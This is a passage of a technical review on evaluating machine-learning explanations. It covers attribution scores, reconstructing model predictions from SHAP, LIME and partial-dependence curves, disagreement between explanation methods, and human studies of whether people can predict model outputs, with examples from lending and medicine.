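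The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity of 90 per cent. A bank can easily run that many on its own model, but a customer can't. The guarantee also fails for decision trees and boosted trees, because their outputs jump and no finite L exists. Queries on either side of a narrow jump might miss it.

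Querying also gives up part of what explanations were supposed to provide. An officer who can look up every answer never has to predict the model, but she may not learn anything she can apply to the next applicant. For that she needs a summary of the answers, which should fit the question.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) proposes a summary of this kind for refused borrowers. Many lenders meet their legal duty to explain a refusal by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon and colleagues instead score each feature by the probability that the applicant can reach the desired decision by changing that feature alone, and they can compute this score for any model. In the additive credit model, two late payments add 0.4 to the applicant's log-odds of default, so they would appear high on a list of SHAP values. But he can't undo them, so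 their responsiveness score would be zero. Paying off a card to bring his debt ratio down to 30 per cent, however, would get him the loan. In tests on lending data, Cheon and colleagues found that the standard lists could give people reasons they couldn't act on, and could explain refusals that no change would have reversed.

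## Automated tests: rebuilding a model's predictions from its explanation

The theorems about attribution describe the worst case, and the bank's model may be nothing like it. To find out how much an explanation reveals about ordinary models, a researcher can try to rebuild a model's predictions from the explanation and compare them with the model's actual predictions on new cases. This is forward simulation with a fixed rule or a second model in place of the loan officer, so researchers can run the test thousands of times. The score reflects the information in the explanation, whether or not a person could use it.

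### A second model as the student

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tests whether explanations help "student" models learn to predict a "teacher" model. The teacher was a neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.5 per cent accuracy. The students were other networks, trained to reproduce the teacher's classifications of between 1,000 and 8,000 reviews. Some students also learned which tenth of the words in each review an attribution method had marked as most important. All the students then predicted the teacher's classifications of new reviews, without explanations. A method's value is the number of percentage points it adds to a student's accuracy in predicting the teacher.

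The researchers withheld explanations from the final test because an explanation can give the answer away. They included a useless method that marks the opening words of a positive review and the next few words of a negative one. A student given these marks during the test could predict every verdict correctly without having learned anything about the teacher. When the marks were available only in training, they lowered one student's accuracy from 91.5 to 82.8 per cent.

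The real methods made little difference to that student, which had 1,000 reviews to learn from. It scored 91.3 per cent with LIME, 92.6 with Integrated Gradients and 93.9 with the teacher's own attention weights, which record how strongly the network draws on each word. LIME, the only model-agnostic method of the three, gave no benefit here. The benefit of explanations also shrank as students saw more examples. In a question-answering task, it was 7.9 points with 250 examples, 2.9 with 4,000 and zero with 16,000.

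*Learning to Scaffold* (2022), which builds on this test, states its key assumption that a student with good explanations should learn to simulate the teacher better than one with bad explanations or none. Selbæk and Hammer object that the gain also depends on the student. A capable student can find patterns in the examples that the explanation never mentioned, and the ranking of two methods can reverse when the student changes. There is a hint of this in Pruthi and colleagues' results, where one weak student improved from 71.1 to 77.1 per cent with LIME but also reached 75.8 with randomly marked words, although that smaller gain could have been chance. They acknowledged the dependence and measured it. Across pairs of students and ways of learning, the rankings of the methods had an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

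The scores may also be a poor guide to how much explanations help people. When Pruthi and colleagues replaced the automated student with crowdworkers, they found no significant differences between methods. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes this mismatch and adds that the automated version did not try to reproduce what a human participant would see. Automated tests can disagree with each other too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared a student test with one in which a judge reads the explanation while predicting. For attributions written out as template sentences, the gains in the two tests were weakly or even negatively correlated.

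### Adding up the curves

Selbæk and Hammer replaced the student with a fixed rule. It is what an analyst would do with a set of printed plots: read off each feature's effect at the applicant's value and add up the readings. The procedure has four steps:

1. Get one curve for each feature. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE) already produce curves. SHAP produces separate numbers for each case, so Selbæk and Hammer explain many training cases, sort them into 20 bins by the feature's value, and join up the average attribution in each bin. They do the same for LIME after converting its slopes to contributions.
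2. Shift each curve up or down so that it averages zero.
3. Predict the model's output for a new case by adding the curves to the average output: g(x) = average + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + …
4. Compare g with the model's actual outputs on cases that the explanation method never saw, and report R².

An R² of 1 means that the curves reproduce the model's predictions perfectly. An R² of 0 means they do no better than predicting the average output for everyone, and a negative R² means they do worse. Only the overall level of the rule can be tuned, so a high score can't be due to a student model's ability to learn.

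In the two-feature model f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, the partial dependence curves are x1 and x2, and the average output is 0.

| x1 | x2 | Model | Sum of curves | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The squared error is 4 in every row, and the variance of the outputs is (16 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 6, so R² = 1 − 4/6, or one third. SHAP does no better here. Its values for x1 are 2 at (1, 1) and 0 at (1, −1), which average to 1, the same as the partial dependence curve. The individual values contain information about the interaction, but a user predicting a new case can use only the average.

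No other pair of curves would do better either. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves has the smallest mean squared error of any additive function. The proof starts by splitting the model into that sum and a remainder:

f(x) = average + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + r(x)

With independent features, the partial dependence curve at a given value is the model's average output among cases with that value. Subtracting the curves therefore leaves a remainder that averages zero at every value of every single feature. In the example r is 2·x1·x2, which is 2 for half of the cases with x1 = 1 and −2 for the other half. Such a remainder is uncorrelated with any function of one feature, and so with any sum of such functions. For any additive function a, then,

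average of (f − a)² = average of (sum of curves − a)² + average of r²

where the sum of curves includes the constant. The last term doesn't depend on a, and the term before it is zero when a is the sum of the curves, so no other choice can have a smaller error.

What the curves can reproduce is the model's additive share:

additive share = 1 − (average of r²) / (variance of f)

In the example, one-feature curves can convey at most 2 of the 6 units of variance, because the other 4 belong to the interaction. A low score can therefore mean that the model is hard to describe with such curves, rather than that the explanation is faulty.

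The proof fails when features are correlated, because partial dependence then averages over unrealistic cases. In that case, other curves can outperform it, so the additive share calculated from partial dependence is no longer an upper limit. On the real data, the other three methods exceeded that share in 48 per cent of comparisons.

### How much of the model the curves recover

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets, on subjects such as wine quality, diabetes, spam and the strength of concrete, and 9 synthetic designs in which they controlled the correlations and interactions. They trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on each. None of the real datasets concerns lending. They left out a standard set of credit data because most of its columns take only two values, and two points are too few to compare the curves that different methods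 draw.

They first checked that the score depends on the explanation. When they shuffled the heights along each curve, R² fell from 0.702 to −0.654 for partial dependence and from 0.798 to −0.416 for SHAP.

The results below are averages over the real datasets and the four families. In the second column of figures, the researchers multiplied each curve by the factor that best fit the model's outputs on the training data.

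| Method | R², curves as drawn | R², curves rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

With the curves as drawn, SHAP recovers about four fifths of the variation in the models' outputs and LIME just over half. SHAP's lead over partial dependence is statistically significant, but the gap between ALE and partial dependence is not. SHAP's lead comes from the correlations in the data. On all five synthetic designs with independent features, SHAP scores slightly worse than partial dependence, by 0.005 on average, as the theorem predicts.

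Rescaling shrinks SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of the difference comes from the height of the curves. Selbæk and Hammer estimate that not rescaling lowers R² by 1 to 2 per cent for typical tabular data, which is what they found on mildly correlated synthetic data. But their figures for real data imply a loss of about 13 per cent for partial dependence. An analyst who adds up the plots by eye would not know to stretch them.

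Another of their controls used no explanation method. They sorted the cases into bins by each feature, averaged the model's outputs in each bin, and rescaled the resulting curves, which scored 0.781. SHAP, ALE and partial dependence all scored higher, but only by 0.02 to 0.04. Selbæk and Hammer conclude from this difference that the explanation methods contribute something of their own. Still, a bank could get most of the same information by plotting its model's scores against each feature and rescaling the curves.

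The averages also leave out the worst failure. Selbæk and Hammer dropped another real dataset because partial dependence described one support vector machine so badly that the case dominated every average. They admit that this removed the clearest real-data example of the failure their theory describes.

### Explaining a black box or fitting an additive model

The curves can also predict the original outcome, such as whether a patient has diabetes. Selbæk and Hammer compared them on this task with the black boxes and with models trained directly on the outcomes.

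| Predictor | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Black boxes, average of four families | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Sum of SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Sum of partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Sum of ALE curves | 0.870 |
| Sum of LIME curves | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer see this as evidence against Cynthia Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model in the first place. The black box predicts better, with an AUC of 0.917 compared with 0.900 for the additive model, and its SHAP curves contain nearly as much information about the outcome as the additive model does.

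The figures support Rudin's advice just as well. An additive model would have shown everything the SHAP curves show, and the curves leave out most of what makes the black box more accurate. Selbæk and Hammer note that describing a complex model with one-feature curves loses the same information as fitting an additive model.

How well the curves reproduce the model she uses matters more to the loan officer. An additive model is the sum of its curves, so they reproduce it exactly, with an R² of 1. For the black boxes, the best R² was about 0.8. If lending data behaved like these datasets, the bank would have to choose between a black box with an AUC 0.017 higher and a model that its curves describe completely. It might reasonably choose the black box, but it couldn't claim that there was no trade-off.

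The test also builds its LIME curves from explanations of 300 training cases, while an officer sees one applicant's explanation at a time. Selbæk and Hammer stress that an explanation can be informative without being understandable. One that spread its content over forty features would score well in their test but be useless in practice. The test also can't measure how well a method describes interactions between features, so a two-feature plot or an anchor that names a combination of conditions can't score higher for showing them.

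### Quality scores that prefer worse explanations

Researchers more often judge explanations with scores that don't involve rebuilding the model. Selbæk and Hammer tested five of these, along with their own, by adding increasing amounts of noise to the explanations' curves or shuffling the curves' heights. They then counted how often each score rated the intact version as better than the damaged one, which guessing would get right half the time.

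| Score | What it measures | Preferred the intact version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether attributions match the change in output when groups of features take average values | 98.0% |
| R² of the summed curves | How well the explanation rebuilds the model | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | Whether attributions predict the effect of small random changes to the input | 73.8% |
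| Sparseness | How far the attributions concentrate on a few features | 34.6% |
| Complexity | How widely the attributions spread over features | 32.4% |

Infidelity could detect heavy noise, but it gave the original curve a better score than a shuffled one only 34.7 per cent of the time. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values, and infidelity depends mainly on size. Sparseness and complexity gave the damaged versions better scores throughout, because noise tends to inflate one feature relative to the rest, which makes an explanation look simpler. These two metrics are not meant to measure faithfulness, and a short explanation is easier to read, but when a benchmark lists them beside faithfulness scores, readers may take a better number for a better explanation.

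The rebuilding test did not beat faithfulness correlation, and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim that it did. They also point out that damaging the curves may favor a test that works by adding up curves.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) reported a more serious failure in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. They used ten models that decide by race or sex on real records but behave differently on artificial inputs, so LIME or SHAP wrongly attributes their decisions to a harmless feature. They scored hand-made explanations, some naming the true feature and some the harmless one. Two established scores measure how much the output changes when someone alters the features that an explanation ranks highest or lowest. In half of the 20 trials, these scores did not rate the true explanation higher, because they rely on those same artificial inputs.

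Their alternative, AXE, rebuilds predictions from real records only. It finds the past cases most similar to the new one on just the few features that an explanation ranks highest, and predicts that the model will give the new case the same answer it gave most of them. On a model of German credit data, the true explanation scored 1.00 and the false one 0.68, and AXE got all ten models right. This was an easy test, since each model used a single feature and each explanation named one. AXE also can't distinguish a feature that the model uses from one that is merely correlated with it, such as the postcode when the model decides by income.

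### When methods disagree

The four methods in Selbæk and Hammer's comparison scored differently because they describe the same model differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms about such differences. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the sizes of the attributions were not comparable between methods, and looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

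Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. One method might list the three main factors in a loan decision as debt ratio (+), late payments (+) and accounts in good standing (−), while another might list late payments (+), debt ratio (+) and income (−).

| Measure | What it counts | Here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Top features that both lists contain | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Those that also have the same position | 0 |
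| Sign agreement | Those that also have the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same position and sign | 0 |

The two remaining measures compare how the methods order a set of features the user chooses. One is rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

They applied the measures to LIME, SHAP and four methods that use the model's gradients. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 features instead of seven. On news articles, most pairs put the same word in the same position for fewer than a tenth of the top words. But LIME and SHAP agreed well on images when the features were whole regions, with a rank correlation of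 0.90.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Of the four, only plain gradients and SmoothGrad report slopes. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct.

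Rawal and colleagues show what this looks like to a user. They explained one neural network's prediction that a 37-year-old patient has diabetes:

- Plain gradients put family history first.
- SHAP put glucose first and counted the patient's body mass index of 31.3 against diabetes.
- LIME counted glucose and body mass index towards diabetes and insulin against it.
- Integrated Gradients counted glucose and body mass index towards diabetes and blood pressure against it.

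SHAP and LIME could give body mass index opposite signs without either being wrong. If the patient's index is slightly below the average in the data, SHAP can give it a negative sign because it lowers the predicted risk compared with the average patient, while LIME gives it a positive sign because a higher index would raise the risk. A doctor who knew this could use both results, but one who saw only the two bar charts couldn't tell whether losing weight would change the prediction.

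Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network to study how they chose between them. When participants saw a disagreement, they picked SHAP 66.7 per cent of the time it was on offer and Gradient × Input 7 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Choosing by intuition defeats one purpose of an explanation, because the explanation of a model that has learned something wrong should look wrong.

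The paper reports that 86 per cent of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements. That figure comes from only the 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method and two suggested measuring something like fidelity. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but the last suggestion is workable. A team could rebuild its own model's predictions from each explanation and keep whichever explanation reproduced them best on the kind of case it cares about.

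Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP explanations from different models that made the same prediction for the same case. Across 20 datasets, 76.8 per cent of the pairs differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8 per cent had none in common. Rawal and colleagues argue that explanations should differ when models reach the same answer in different ways, and an officer who has to predict one particular model needs them to differ.

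### Making use of many explanations

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, treats this variety as a resource and proves the "wrong" part as a theorem. Suppose an explanation predicts outcomes about as well as the true rule on ordinary data, but has an extra error of at least δ on some group of cases. If the share of such cases then grows, with a fraction λ of the data now coming from that group alone, the explanation's extra error is at least λδ minus a small constant. For this reason, an explanation could stop working when a bank starts lending to a new kind of customer.

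Li illustrates the variety with 10,000 simulated credit scores:

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

Five kinds of accurate model trained on these scores had slightly different average SHAP values. All five ranked inquiries first and credit history second, as the formula does. Only the order of the two nearly tied features at the bottom varied.

Li's system, RashomonLLM, uses the variety by having a language model write many explanations. One copy studies past cases and writes rules for predicting the outcome. Another applies the rules, and a third rewrites them based on the mistakes. The system repeats this from 50 differently worded prompts, hiding a random fifth of the features in each round. It then breaks the explanations into separate claims and keeps those that appear in more than half of the explanations.

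On data about customers leaving a bank, RashomonLLM had an AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.906 for the winning entry in a public competition and 0.901 for the foundation model TabPFN-3. Li concludes that explanation and accuracy can support each other and need not be traded off. But the variety of explanations contributed little of the gain, since accuracy was 91.8 per cent with 10 explanations, 92.1 with 50 and 92.0 with 200. Revising the rules mattered far more, since a single pass without revision reached only 73.6 per cent.

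RashomonLLM also doesn't explain a model the bank already has. Li counts an explanation as faithful if it is close to the real relationship between the features and the outcome, so the rules describe customers rather than the bank's model. To benefit from them, the bank would have to replace its model with a language model that follows written rules. Even then, an officer who knew the rules might not be able to predict every output. The same language model reached 90.3 per cent accuracy on the bank data without any explanation, so it can draw on much that the rules don't contain.

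## Experiments in which people predict a model's output

SHAP's curves can reproduce about four fifths of the variation in a tabular model's outputs if someone adds them up correctly. A loan officer has to remember what the explanations of earlier applicants had in common, notice which features matter for the current applicant, and combine them in her head. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers ran most of the main experiments on whether people can do this. The models they used are old, but people's memory and arithmetic haven't changed, so the results still have some bearing on newer models.

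### What a fair test needs

Participants can do well on the test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In 2020, Hase and Bansal built four safeguards into their experiments, a combination that no earlier study had used.

The researchers explained some cases to participants and tested them on others, because an explanation can reveal the output it explains. Three earlier studies had used the same cases for explanation and testing.

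They also measured how well people could predict the model's output after studying the same examples without explanations. Otherwise, anything people learned from the examples alone would be credited to the explanations.

Half of the test cases were ones that the model got wrong. Suppose a credit model is right about 83 per cent of applicants. Someone who judges borrowers well but knows nothing about the model could predict up to 83 per cent of its outputs just by saying who will repay. If half the cases are the model's mistakes, the same person would predict only half of the outputs correctly, which is no better than guessing at random.

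Finally, participants had to answer every item, which Ribeiro and colleagues had not required when they tested Anchors in 2018. If people can skip items, a method whose rules cover one applicant in fifty is scored only on that applicant.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found two weaknesses in Hase and Bansal's design. Every participant took the test first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. Participants also saw the true answers while learning, which don't affect the model's output and may be distracting. Colin and colleagues gave each participant only one condition and left out the true answers. They also added a group that saw a sham explanation, a map of the eye-catching parts of each image that didn't depend on the model. If the sham helped too, the benefit of real explanations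 might come only from participants looking at the images more carefully.

Practice probably didn't distort Hase and Bansal's results much, because it would have raised the scores for all five of their methods, and several scores hardly rose.

### Five methods on two kinds of data

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken a computer science or statistics course. The students had to pass a screening test on the explanation method and the procedure. Ten of them came back for a second round with new data and a new method. The study collected 2,166 responses in total.

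One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and was right 81 per cent of the time. The other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83 per cent of the time. Both were small neural networks. The students saw explanations from one of five methods:

- LIME, limited to five features.
- Anchors.
- Decision boundary, which changes the input step by step until the prediction flips and shows the steps.
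- Prototype, which shows the most similar of a few dozen stored cases and the features that make it similar.
- Composite, which shows a combination of the other four.

LIME, Anchors and the decision boundary method are model-agnostic, but the prototype method is not. It replaces the network's final layer with one that classifies each input by its nearest stored case, so a bank would have to change its model to use it.

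In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. They couldn't look at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, its true answer, the model's output and an altered version of the case, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this once without an explanation and once with an explanation of the original output. The model's output stayed the same for half of the altered cases, so always answering "no change" would have been correct 50 per cent of the time.

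Without explanations, the students predicted the model's output correctly 62.7 per cent of the time on text and 70.7 per cent on tabular data. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to their accuracy, with the 95 per cent margin of error. The first two columns of figures divide the responses by type of data, and the last two the same responses by type of test.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
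| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the twenty figures are statistically significant: LIME's gain of 11.25 points on tabular data and the prototype method's gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual tests. LIME's gain is large enough to matter, since it would take an officer from 71 correct predictions in 100 to 82. But the confidence interval runs from about 2 points, which she would hardly notice, to 20, which would remove most of her mistakes.

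Even the conclusion that LIME helps is uncertain. The study made ten comparisons, one for each combination of method and data type. If none of the methods had any effect, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive at the usual significance threshold. LIME's p-value of 0.014 is above the 0.005 threshold that the simplest correction for ten comparisons would set. Most of the intervals are also wide enough to include a gain of ten points or more. Some combinations had as few as three complete tests, so one unusually quick or slow student could change the average. Hase and Bansal say that readers should treat the results with caution, and that other methods may help by an amount they couldn't detect.

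One example from the study shows how an explanation can fail to answer a counterfactual question. The text model classified a sentence about a "bittersweet" film that was "rich with human events" as positive. In the altered version, "bittersweet" became "teary", two other words changed, and the output became negative. The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied once that word was replaced, and it didn't help the students predict the new output. LIME listed the three words that changed, but their weights were below 0.04 against a starting value of 0.91, which gave little reason to expect the output to flip. Only 7 of 13 answers were right.

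LIME did better when the altered sentence still contained the important words. In a lukewarm review, it gave large positive weights to "funny" and "moment", and both words remained in the altered version. Five of the six students who saw a LIME or prototype explanation correctly predicted that the output would stay positive, up from three before they saw it.

LIME may have helped only on the census data because features recur more often in tables than in text. Every person in the census data has an age, an occupation and a number of working hours, so what a student learns about one person's hours applies to the next, whereas a word like "bittersweet" may never come up again. If so, lending is a favourable case for LIME, because every application has the same fields.

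Students rated the composite method among the best, at 5.1 out of 7 on tabular data, but it improved the accuracy of their predictions there by only 0.3 percentage points, so supplying more explanations won't necessarily help. Ratings were generally a poor guide to how well an explanation helped students predict. Hase and Bansal asked students whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", and compared the ratings with their answers in the counterfactual test. On tabular data, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. That range allows for a modest link, but a bank that asked its officers which explanations they liked would learn little about which ones helped them predict.

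### Fake hotel reviews

Some of the students had said they couldn't remember what they had learned from the explanations by the time they took the test. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tried to remove that problem. They alternated two training examples with one test example, and during training they let participants edit a review, see the prediction, the model's confidence and the explanation change within seconds, and try again.

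The 173 crowdworkers had to predict whether a model would label a hotel review as genuine or fake. People spot fake reviews with only around 60 per cent accuracy, so the crowdworkers couldn't rely much on their own judgement. They spent about 90 minutes each and tried an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's output for roughly 225 different texts.

One of the two models was logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word. Its explanation showed those weights directly as coloured highlights, so it was not an approximation that could misrepresent the model. Participants who saw the weights correctly predicted the model's output 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for those who didn't. The difference was not significant, and both groups did little better than chance.

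This fits Lipton's warning that a linear model with enough features is hard to follow. A person who knows that "my" and "family" count towards "fake" still has to weigh them against a hundred other words, which no one can do just by looking.

The other model was BERT, a language network, and again no explanation clearly improved prediction:

| Explanation of BERT | Correct predictions | Average fall in confidence after test edits |
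| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points |
| Word weights from a linear copy | 60.5% | 14.9 points |
| The same weights plus a list of cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 points |

Arora and colleagues made the linear copy by training a second model to imitate BERT's labels on 13,700 reviews from a travel site. This method is also model-agnostic, but it describes the whole model rather than a single prediction. The cue words were the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

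The last column comes from a different task, in which people edited a review to make the model less confident of its original label, without explanations and relying on what they remembered. Participants who had studied the cue words flipped the model's label on 31.6 per cent of reviews, compared with 12.4 per cent for those who had trained without explanations. LIME gave no benefit here either, although people had paid attention to it. In training, about half of the words they replaced were among the fifth that LIME had highlighted most strongly.

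Editing a review to lower the model's confidence is easier than predicting the model's output, because a participant only has to remove one word that she knows counts towards "fake". To predict the output, she has to know how everything in the review adds up. A refused applicant is in a similar position to the editor, since he only needs to find one change that will improve his score and doesn't have to predict the score itself.

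The linear copy also lets us compare the information in an explanation with what people learn from it. On the travel-site reviews, the copy agreed with BERT 88.2 per cent of the time, while people who had studied the copy's weights agreed with BERT at most 60.5 per cent of the time. The two figures come from different reviews, but the gap of nearly 28 points is too large for that to explain. High fidelity in an automated test is therefore weak evidence that people will predict the model well.

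### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues found that the same explanations could be very helpful in one task and useless in another. They recruited 1,150 people online for short sessions and gave each person one of three image tasks. Participants studied five images with the model's labels, predicted its labels for seven new images, and repeated this twice with fresh images. They saw explanations only while studying, but they could look back at the examples during the test, so memory did not affect the comparison.

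The explanations were heat maps from six attribution methods. Only Occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, is model-agnostic. The other five need the network's gradients.

The first model had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the third round, people without explanations predicted its labels correctly 62.9 per cent of the time. People given Occlusion explanations reached 78.1 per cent, and those given explanations from Grad-CAM, the best gradient-based method, reached 84.1 per cent. People shown sham maps did slightly worse than those shown none, so the benefit didn't come from extra attention.

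The second model distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which most people can't do. Three of the gradient methods helped people predict its output. With SmoothGrad, for example, their accuracy in the last round was 86.3 per cent, compared with 78.6 without explanations. The gain from Occlusion was not significant.

In the third task, a standard image network labelled photographs of red foxes and kit foxes and got half of them wrong. No explanation method helped people predict its labels, and they predicted correctly about 60 per cent of the time whatever they were shown.

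To explain the difference, Colin and colleagues first checked whether the heat maps for the foxes were less faithful. They measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels each method ranked highest and seeing how far the network's score fell. The maps for the foxes were no worse by this measure, and in the two tasks where explanations helped, some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores. The complexity of the maps didn't explain the failure either.

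They think the reason is that a heat map shows which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not which features of those parts matter. If the map highlights the snow, a person can guess the rule at once. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the person still doesn't know which ear shape counts towards which label. The highlighted regions of the two classes also looked more alike in the fox task than in the other two, which fits this hypothesis. Three tasks are too few to establish it, but it is consistent with the results on text. The explanations helped most when the model followed a rule that a person could put into a few words.

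### Whether interpretable models are easier to predict

To test the second claim of the accepted view, researchers have to measure both how well a model performs and how well people understand it. Three groups have measured both with the same models.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran the most careful of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which kept performance fixed. Their four experiments involved 3,800 people in total, and they published their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model that used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants could see the formula and others couldn't. The two models were about equally accurate, and their predictions were identical after rounding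 on the apartments used to compare them, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the model looked.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments with the model's predictions and the true prices, then guessed what the model would predict for new apartments. As expected, the group that could see the two-feature formula made the smallest errors. They could work out the answer because the formula added $350,000 for each extra bathroom and $1,000 for each extra square foot. The group that could see the eight-feature formula made the largest errors and did worse than people who saw no formula and had only the ten examples. A second experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country gave the same result.

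People predicted the model's output less accurately when they saw its eight-term linear formula than when they didn't, even though that formula is far simpler than many of the additive models that benchmarks count as interpretable. To predict the output of an explainable boosting machine with twenty curves, an officer would have to look up and add twenty numbers. Software could do this for her, but then she would be running the model rather than predicting its output.

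Better predictions of the model's output didn't lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula stayed no closer to the model's predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model, though everyone would have done better by copying the model. For an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model set the price far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

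Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and the difference between visible and hidden formulas disappeared. It had also been absent in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

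In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) tested the familiar chart of performance against explainability more directly. They trained five types of model on two medical tasks, detecting heart disease from 13 features and brain tumours from scans. About 100 medical students per task rated how well each model explained its predictions, from 1 to 7.

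| Model | Heart: accuracy | Heart: median rating | Brain: accuracy | Brain: median rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

The students rated linear regression no more explainable than the support vector machine, a black box, although the usual chart puts linear regression at the most explainable end. They rated both tree-based models much higher. Herm and colleagues conclude that the models fall into three groups rather than along a smooth curve.

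The ratings may reflect how the models were displayed more than the models themselves. The students did not see all 100 trees in the random forest, so its display looked much like that of a single tree. The neural network came with no explanation. When the researchers showed another 98 students the same tumour detector with a picture of the area that influenced its decision, the median rating rose to 6, as high as for any model in the first experiment.

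The linear model's accuracy of 44.5 per cent is also worse than answering "no tumour" every time, which would be right for about 55 per cent of the brain scans. Above all, the students never had to predict a model's output. Since ratings did not predict success in Hase and Bansal's tests, the students' ratings can't show which model a doctor could predict.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) asked participants to predict a model's output. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. The education group used models that predict which Portuguese pupils will fail their final year, and the property group used models that predict whether a house near Seattle will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant worked with one black box (a random forest, with or without SHAP charts) and one interpretable model (a decision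 tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula).

People predicted the black boxes about as well as the interpretable models, with no significant difference on average. In education they did best with the random forest without SHAP, and in housing with the random forest with SHAP. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. People with a decision tree were the worst at identifying their model's most important feature, because many named the feature at the top of the diagram whether or not it was the most important.

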